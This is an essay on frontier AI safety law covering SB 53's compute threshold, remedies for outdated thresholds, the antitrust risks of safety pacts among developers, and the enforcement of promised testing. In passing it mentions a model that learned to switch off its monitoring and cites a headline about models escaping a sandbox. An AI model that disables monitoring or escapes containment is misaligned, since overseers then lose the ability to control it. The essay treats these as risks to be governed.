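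A simple calculation shows when the protection is worth the rigidity. Suppose a safeguard produces a net benefit of b a year if it works and wastes c a year if it doesn't, and that a trial period reveals which is true. Without a lock, officials will scrap a useless safeguard after the trial, but there is also a probability r that lobbying will kill a useful one. If q is the probability that the safeguard works, a lock is better when

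q × r × b > (1 − q) × c.

The left side is the expected benefit of stopping lobbyists from repealing a safeguard that works, and the right side is the expected cost of keeping one that doesn't. Suppose b is $30 million and c is $20 million. If legislators are 90% sure that the safeguard works, a lock is worthwhile once the chance of a wrongful repeal exceeds about 7%. If they are only 50% sure, that chance must exceed 67%. If they are only 30% sure, a lock isn't worthwhile even if a wrongful repeal is certain without it.

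The trial period is the weak point, because ten years without a catastrophe may prove very little about whether a safeguard against a rare one works. Supporters of a lock can say that lobbyists will treat those years as proof that the safeguard was unnecessary, while opponents can say that a useless safeguard would look just as successful.

Both points favour locking in the duties that don't depend on a technical guess. A ban on silencing employees who report dangers and a duty to tell the state about serious incidents are unlikely to become obsolete. But a particular test, or the threshold for which models the law covers, may be out of date within a year.

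One-way rules also face the democratic objection that one legislature should not bind the next. This objection is much weaker against an ordinary statute than against a constitutional clause, because a later Congress can repeal a statute. The appliance clause only requires Congress to do the repealing itself, in public, instead of leaving it to an agency.

### The threshold that fell behind

Several frontier AI laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the California Department of Technology, the total under SB 53 includes operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which come later in training.

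In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer operations to train than the law's threshold. The post added that "in many cases they used considerably less" (quoted in backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning, so they are comparable with the law's total. A reply to the LessWrong post points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to be above the threshold.

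Under SB 53, a company that has trained even one model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer, and if its revenue is high enough, it must publish a framework. But the report required at release and the main categories of reportable incident cover only models above that threshold. If a rival built equally capable models and kept every one of them below the threshold, it would not be a frontier developer, and its safety staff would not have the act's whistleblower protections.

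In 2025 most commentators worried about the opposite problem, that a fixed compute threshold would come to cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presented SB 53's yearly review as a guard against this "scope creep".

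As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Better training methods also let the best developers get the same result with fewer operations. A fixed threshold could then cover dozens of ordinary models and still miss some of the most capable ones.

If training becomes g times more efficient each year, the computing power needed to match a model that sat exactly on the line falls to

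10²⁶ / gᵗ operations after t years.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warned of this drift, using an estimate that efficiency doubles every 16 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated a gain of about sixfold a year.

| Years after the law sets the line | Efficiency doubles every 16 months | Efficiency grows sixfold a year |
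|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

At the faster rate, a developer could match the original model after two years with less than 3% of the computing power. The figures are rough, and a developer may use the efficiency gain to build a stronger model rather than to use less computing power. Still, Kaplan's disclosure shows that the drift has already affected at least one leading company.

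California's floor weakened because the thing it measured changed while the legal text stayed the same. A non-waiver clause would not have prevented this. The federal minimum wage has weakened in a similar way. It last rose in 2009, to $7.25 an hour, and inflation has since cut its purchasing power by about a third.

California considered letting officials update legal definitions as AI developed. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition of a covered model every year by regulation, according to the California Legislature's digest. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer", as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in July 2025. Under the enacted version, the Department of Technology can recommend changes, but only the Legislature can enact them.

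When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a law covering only the most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A year later he signed SB 53, which also sets its threshold by computing power.

### Four ways to keep a floor up to date

A sunset date makes a rule expire unless lawmakers renew it. This removes obsolete rules, but it can also remove useful ones. A federal law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed on September 30, 2025, because Congress did not renew it in time. Congress revived it temporarily that November. If a safety duty has a sunset date, its opponents can end it by delaying renewal.

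A sunset would be better applied to the compute threshold. A statute could provide that the threshold falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ after two years unless the regulator sets another figure and explains why. If the regulator delayed, the law would cover more models, and developers that disliked the result would have a reason to press for a decision.

They would certainly complain. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, said on November 30, 2026 that a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs would burden smaller developers. He put the cutoff at about one-hundredth of the level of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later suggests that the gap is much smaller for many Claude models. But the concern about small companies is fair, and a revenue test like SB 53's could exempt them from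 the most expensive duties.

Scheduled review is gentler, but it works only if the reviewer can act. US appliance law requires the Energy Department to review each standard at least every six years and forbids it to weaken them. The department had missed so many earlier deadlines that in 2006 it settled a lawsuit by agreeing to a new timetable for 22 types of product. California's first review of the SB 53 definitions is due by January 1, 2027. The state's Department of Technology stopped taking public comments for that review on June 1, six months before Kaplan's post, but it can still read the post.

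Substitution lets a new safeguard replace an old one if it protects at least as well. French law already applies such a test to company agreements, which may depart from a sector agreement on a reserved subject if they offer "at least equivalent guarantees". For an AI threshold, the obvious substitute is a measure of what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using computing power only as a first filter, which regulators should update and combine with other measures.

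Each candidate measure has faults. Ho and colleagues combine many benchmarks into one scale because single benchmarks go out of date within years or even months. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it would miss abilities a model gains later. A developer also can't know its model's final score before training begins, and California's reviewers must consider how early a company can tell whether the law will apply to it.

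Computing power does well on that last point, but it is hard for outsiders to check, which the reviewers must also weigh. Kaplan says public estimates of the computing power behind Claude have typically been too high.

The safest substitution would add the new test before removing the old one:

a model is covered if its training compute > 10²⁶ or its capability score > a set level.

Because a model is covered if it meets either test, adding the capability test can only bring in more models. After a year the regulator could compare the two lists. If the capability test had covered every model of concern on the compute list and a few others, dropping the compute test would not weaken the rule. If it had missed some, the regulator would know which ones and could ask why.

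The fourth remedy is an emergency exception. A power company under attack might need a repaired model today, and a statute requiring ten days of outside testing first would do more harm than good. But such exceptions tend to spread. The EPA may waive its fuel rules for up to 20 days at a time when supplies run short. Since 2022 it has allowed summer sales of petrol with 15% ethanol by renewing the waiver every few weeks, turning an emergency measure into something close to a seasonal policy. An AI statute could allow one short exception, require the missed tests as soon as the danger passes, and make the regulator ask the legislature for any extension.

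Emergencies can also call for stricter rules. A November 2026 report for Newsom recommended that California be able to order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. It also proposed state baseline standards for all AI companies, which would make the 10²⁶ threshold matter less (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the Legislature on the recommendations from January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). California may therefore raise its floor before the first scheduled review leads to any change in SB 53.

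## Who may agree on stronger safeguards, and who can enforce them

A one-way rule keeps stricter agreements valid, but competition law may still forbid rival developers to make them, and contract law may leave the people they protect with no right to enforce them.

### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, without considering any justification.

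A developer that promises a bank 24-hour notice of incidents faces little risk under competition law, because the two don't compete. Agreements among developers are riskier, and the risk depends on what they agree to do.

Sharing test results is the safest kind of cooperation under competition law. If one developer warns another that a training method taught its model to switch off monitoring, both can still sell whatever they like. They would risk breaking the law if they also exchanged prices or release dates, because each could then compete less hard.

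A common standard, such as ten days of outside testing before release, restricts everyone who adopts it. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to standards because many standards help buyers, but companies can use one to shut out a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code, which many local governments adopt as law. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by 394 to 390. A jury awarded a plastic-pipe maker $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples, and the Supreme Court refused to give the leading steel company antitrust immunity.

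Jointly delaying a product carries the most legal risk, because an agreement among rivals to produce less is a classic cartel. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has found a fix. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal pact among the companies risks being illegal per se. The scheme is easier to defend if each company instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product.

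The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an unlawful agreement. Safety might not be a defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, where the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years litigating the question.

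### California and the carmakers

The closest precedent for an agreement above a legal minimum is California's July 2019 agreement with Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen. The federal government planned to freeze its emission standards at the 2020 level, an average of about 37 miles per gallon. The four companies agreed to tighten their own standards nationwide by 3.7% a year from 2022 to 2026, reaching about 50 miles per gallon.

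President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter in August, and the Justice Department soon opened an antitrust inquiry into whether the carmakers had colluded. Makan Delrahim, who ran its antitrust division, argued in a newspaper article that a popular goal does not excuse collusion. The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action. In June 2020, John Elias, a career official in the division, told Congress that the division's political leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after the president's tweets.

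The carmakers had good defences. Each had made its commitment to the state, and companies may lobby a government together without breaking antitrust law. They also kept competing on price, design and much else. But no court ruled on the deal, so it is a weak precedent. The inquiry does not seem to have deterred the companies much, since all four signed binding agreements in August 2020 and Volvo joined them.

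A state could copy this design for AI by signing the same testing terms separately with each of five developers. The developers would have less protection from antitrust claims if they first agreed on the terms among themselves and then asked the state to sign. Courts let a state replace competition with regulation, but private companies that rely on this usually have to show that the state actively supervises them.

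### From sharing warnings to slowing down together

AI developers already cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), three of them have used it to share information about Chinese competitors that train models on the answers of American models. The International Center for Law & Economics says the companies were still unsure how much they could lawfully share. Sharing this information protects the companies' own products, so it is only modest evidence that they would cooperate as readily to protect other people.

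Official guidance on collaboration between competitors is thin. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines in late 2024, as Just Security recounts, and were still working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The free-market group CEI has asked the agencies to include a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security. But Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already gives developers more room to coordinate than the debate suggests.

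In 2026 the discussion moved from sharing warnings to slowing down. In July, senior employees of several developers signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work and asking the US government to support a global effort. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace and arguing that the government should at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposals. Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and his policy chief said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

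Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on September 18. Their complaint, quoted in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), alleges an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They object to rivals agreeing to delay improvements for customers. They don't claim that the safety worries are fake, and they accept that any company may slow down alone or ask Congress for rules.

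The public statements alone look like a weak basis for the claim. Executives who say that slowing down would be wise have not agreed which product to delay or for how long, and the Supreme Court requires more than parallel behaviour. The private talks may matter more if they produced terms. Damages could be large. If ten million subscribers had each overpaid by $1 a month for a year, they would have lost $120 million, and the companies would owe triple that, or $360 million.

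Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord carries less antitrust risk than a slowdown because a company can accept an audit without delaying anything. But a president can't exempt companies from the Sherman Act by hosting the signing.

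### The proposed exemption and its opponents

A bill from Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would create the exemption directly. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) records that it was introduced on July 23 and referred to the Judiciary Committee. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could share information about serious AI security risks, including weapons development and loss of human control. They could also agree to delay training or releasing a model if they first notified the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the scope of the restriction.

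The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of their conduct had another purpose. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase AI security risks overall, for instance by letting a careless rival take the lead.

Developers would have to notify the department but would not need its approval, and the notice would stay secret, so a smaller competitor might never learn what the leading developers had agreed. The bill expressly excludes price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts from its exemption, but only for the sharing of information. For joint delays, the public's protection would depend on the "exclusive purpose" test and on officials noticing a problem.

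Opponents fear that the leading companies would use an exemption to protect their lead. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would support one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that Trump administration officials dismissed the companies' request as an attempt to shield themselves from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei proposed slowing the race while his own company was winning it. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both regulation and an exemption. That criticism seems unfair to me, because a company that truly wanted everyone to slow down would have reason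 to try both.

The fear of collusion has a strong precedent. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over diesel exhaust. They and Daimler had held lawful technical meetings on how to clean it, but had also assured one another that none would clean it better than the law required, although they had the technology. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The carmakers had treated the legal minimum as a maximum, whereas a one-way rule is meant to let private agreements exceed the minimum. Such a rule would not have stopped them, because they had not agreed to go below it.

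Even a standard written in good faith can burden small firms more than large ones. A $2 million audit costs 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, and 10% for one that earns $20 million. If the large companies write the standard, they have little reason to look for a cheaper test that works as well.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it plans to challenge a proposal. One warned of the "long history" of industries that used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. A letter would reassure developers that want to share test results. But it does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

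For joint delays, Felstead prefers a statute that makes every frontier developer stop when its model crosses a set threshold, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with anyone. This is a strong and rather neglected argument for a legal minimum. The statute would achieve what the developers may not lawfully agree among themselves, and it would also cover a company that would have refused to sign. By November, Amodei (2026) was asking for legislation of this general kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. If Congress wants an exemption in the meantime, it could require the department's approval, publish the terms of each delay and let the permission lapse after 90 days.

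### Who can sue over a broken promise

Even if an agreement is lawful, the doctrine of privity normally allows only the parties to sue to enforce it. The main exception is for a third-party beneficiary, someone outside the contract whom the parties meant to help. If a father pays a builder to repair his daughter's roof and it still leaks, she may be able to sue, but a neighbour can't sue just because the repair would have made his own house look better.

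California applies the exception narrowly. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), a worker claimed that her employer's payroll company had miscalculated her wages. The state's Supreme Court held that she could not sue on the contract between the two companies because its main purpose was to help her employer, even though she stood to gain from accurate payroll. People living near a data centre, or anyone a pathogen might infect, would face the same difficulty in suing on a developer's contract.

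Who can enforce a supplier safety code depends largely on how it is drafted. Workers at factories in China, Bangladesh and elsewhere sued Wal-Mart for failing to enforce the labour standards in its supply contracts. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 2009 because Wal-Mart had kept a right to inspect the factories but had not promised anyone that it would. After the Rana Plaza building collapse killed more than 1,100 people in Bangladesh in 2013, clothing brands signed an accord with trade unions that the unions could enforce through arbitration. The unions took brands to arbitration, and one agreed in 2018 to pay $2.3 million, most of it to repair unsafe factories. The unions could do this because they had signed the accord, and an AI agreement could similarly include a safety organisation as a signatory with the right to enforce it.

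A legislature can also let a regulator enforce a private code. American stockbrokers must follow the rules of FINRA, a private body that their industry funds. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves most of those rules and can take a broker to court for breaking them. State attorneys general can already enforce AI developers' published frameworks, but they usually cannot enforce a promise that appears only in a private contract unless it misleads someone.

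Regulators and customers both need to find out about a breach, and auditors and employees are the most likely to notice one. An auditor can rarely sue over what it finds, and its own contract may forbid it from telling anyone but the developer. An engineer who reveals that the company skipped extra tests it had promised a bank may also lack protection, because California's whistleblower laws cover reports of legal violations and serious dangers, and a breach of contract may not count as either.

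Employees have much more power when the customer is the federal government. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows that a contractor has defrauded the government can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. Brian Markus, a former employee of the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, alleged that the company misstated how well it met the cybersecurity terms in its federal contracts. The company settled for $9 million in 2022 without admitting liability, and Markus received $2.61 million. A developer that falsely told a federal agency it had completed 20 days of outside testing would run a similar risk.

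### How arbitration weakens a right without removing it

Jacob Lewis was a technical writer at Epic Systems, a medical-software company in Wisconsin. In 2014 Epic emailed its staff an agreement requiring them to take wage disputes to private arbitration individually, and treated anyone who kept working as having accepted it. Lewis later sued on behalf of himself and his colleagues, claiming Epic owed them overtime.

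In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the company. The majority held that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce such agreements as written, and that workers' right under labour law to act together does not include a right to bring group lawsuits. Lewis kept his right to overtime, but Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg explained in her dissent why that right might be worth little. She cited an earlier case against the accounting firm Ernst & Young, in which a worker would probably have had to spend $200,000 to recover about $3,734, half in overtime and half in damages.

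Claimants have partly solved this problem by filing thousands of individual cases at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers, with fees of about $9.5 million. The tactic requires thousands of people with the same complaint, so it would be of little use to a developer's 40 hospital customers.

Suppose a statute gives each of those hospitals a right to notice within 72 hours, and the developer's contracts require separate, confidential arbitration. A late notice might cost a hospital $30,000, while proving it might cost $100,000, so no hospital has a reason to bring a case alone. If one does, the other 39 may never hear about it. If all 40 could bring a single case, they could share the $100,000 cost and claim $1.2 million.

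After the AT&T decision on class-action waivers, a state can't easily let people go to court despite an arbitration agreement. Congress can, as it did in 2022 for people who allege sexual harassment at work. Public enforcers can also sue despite such agreements. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a worker's arbitration agreement did not bind the federal agency that sued over his dismissal, because the agency had never signed it.

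### One promise of outside testing

Suppose a developer promises a cloud provider that an independent laboratory will test each new model for 20 days before release. The provider sells access to the model to a chemical company, which uses it to help run a plant. The developer ends the testing after five days. A flaw that the laboratory had not yet found causes a gas leak, which damages the plant and injures a woman who lives nearby.

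| Who sues | Claim | Likely remedy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Breach of contract by the developer | Money for its own losses, or a right to end the contract | It may have lost little, and the contract may cap damages |
| Chemical company | Breach of contract by the cloud provider | Money for the damaged plant | The provider may not have repeated the promise |
| Chemical company | Third-party beneficiary claim against the developer | The same | Many contracts rule out such claims |
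| Injured neighbour | Carelessness by the chemical company or the developer | Money for her injuries | She must prove that the missing tests would have prevented the leak |
| State attorney general | Breach of the developer's framework | A fine, up to $1 million per violation in California | The promise may appear only in the contract |

The cloud provider has the clearest claim but the least reason to bring it. If it had known about the breach before the accident, it could have asked a court to order the remaining 15 days of testing. But that would have delayed a product it wanted to sell, for the benefit of people who weren't its customers. The contract could give it a stronger reason to sue by setting a sum the developer must pay it for each missing day. At $200,000 a day, the developer would owe $3 million, though courts won't enforce a sum far out of proportion to the likely loss.

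The neighbour almost certainly can't sue on the contract, because neither company made it for her benefit. She can use the broken promise as evidence of carelessness. But she must also show that the missing tests would probably have found the flaw, which means a chance above 50%. If each day of testing has a 5% chance of finding it, the chance that 15 more days would have done so is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%,

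and she just succeeds on this point. If the developer had skipped only ten days, the figure would be 40% and she would fail. In the EU, the Product Liability Directive would spare her from proving carelessness, and a court could presume the causal link if technical complexity made it excessively hard to prove.

A federal statute could close most of these gaps:

> (1) A developer that promises outside testing to a customer must send the promise to the regulator. The customer or the regulator may ask a court to order the testing. (2) Anyone who resells access to the model must pass the promise on to its own customers. (3) No arbitration term prevents a customer from going to court, alone or with others, over a duty under this Act or a promise of testing. (4) If a developer skips promised testing and the model then injures someone, the developer must prove that the testing would not have prevented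 the injury.

Part 1 lets the regulator act before anyone is hurt, when the cloud provider is unwilling to act. Part 3 has to be federal because of the Federal Arbitration Act. Part 4 would help the neighbour most when nobody can estimate the chance of finding a flaw, as is usual. It would also make promises riskier, so some developers would promise fewer days of testing. Congress could limit that effect by also applying part 4 to the testing the statute requires, so that a developer could not avoid the burden entirely by promising nothing.
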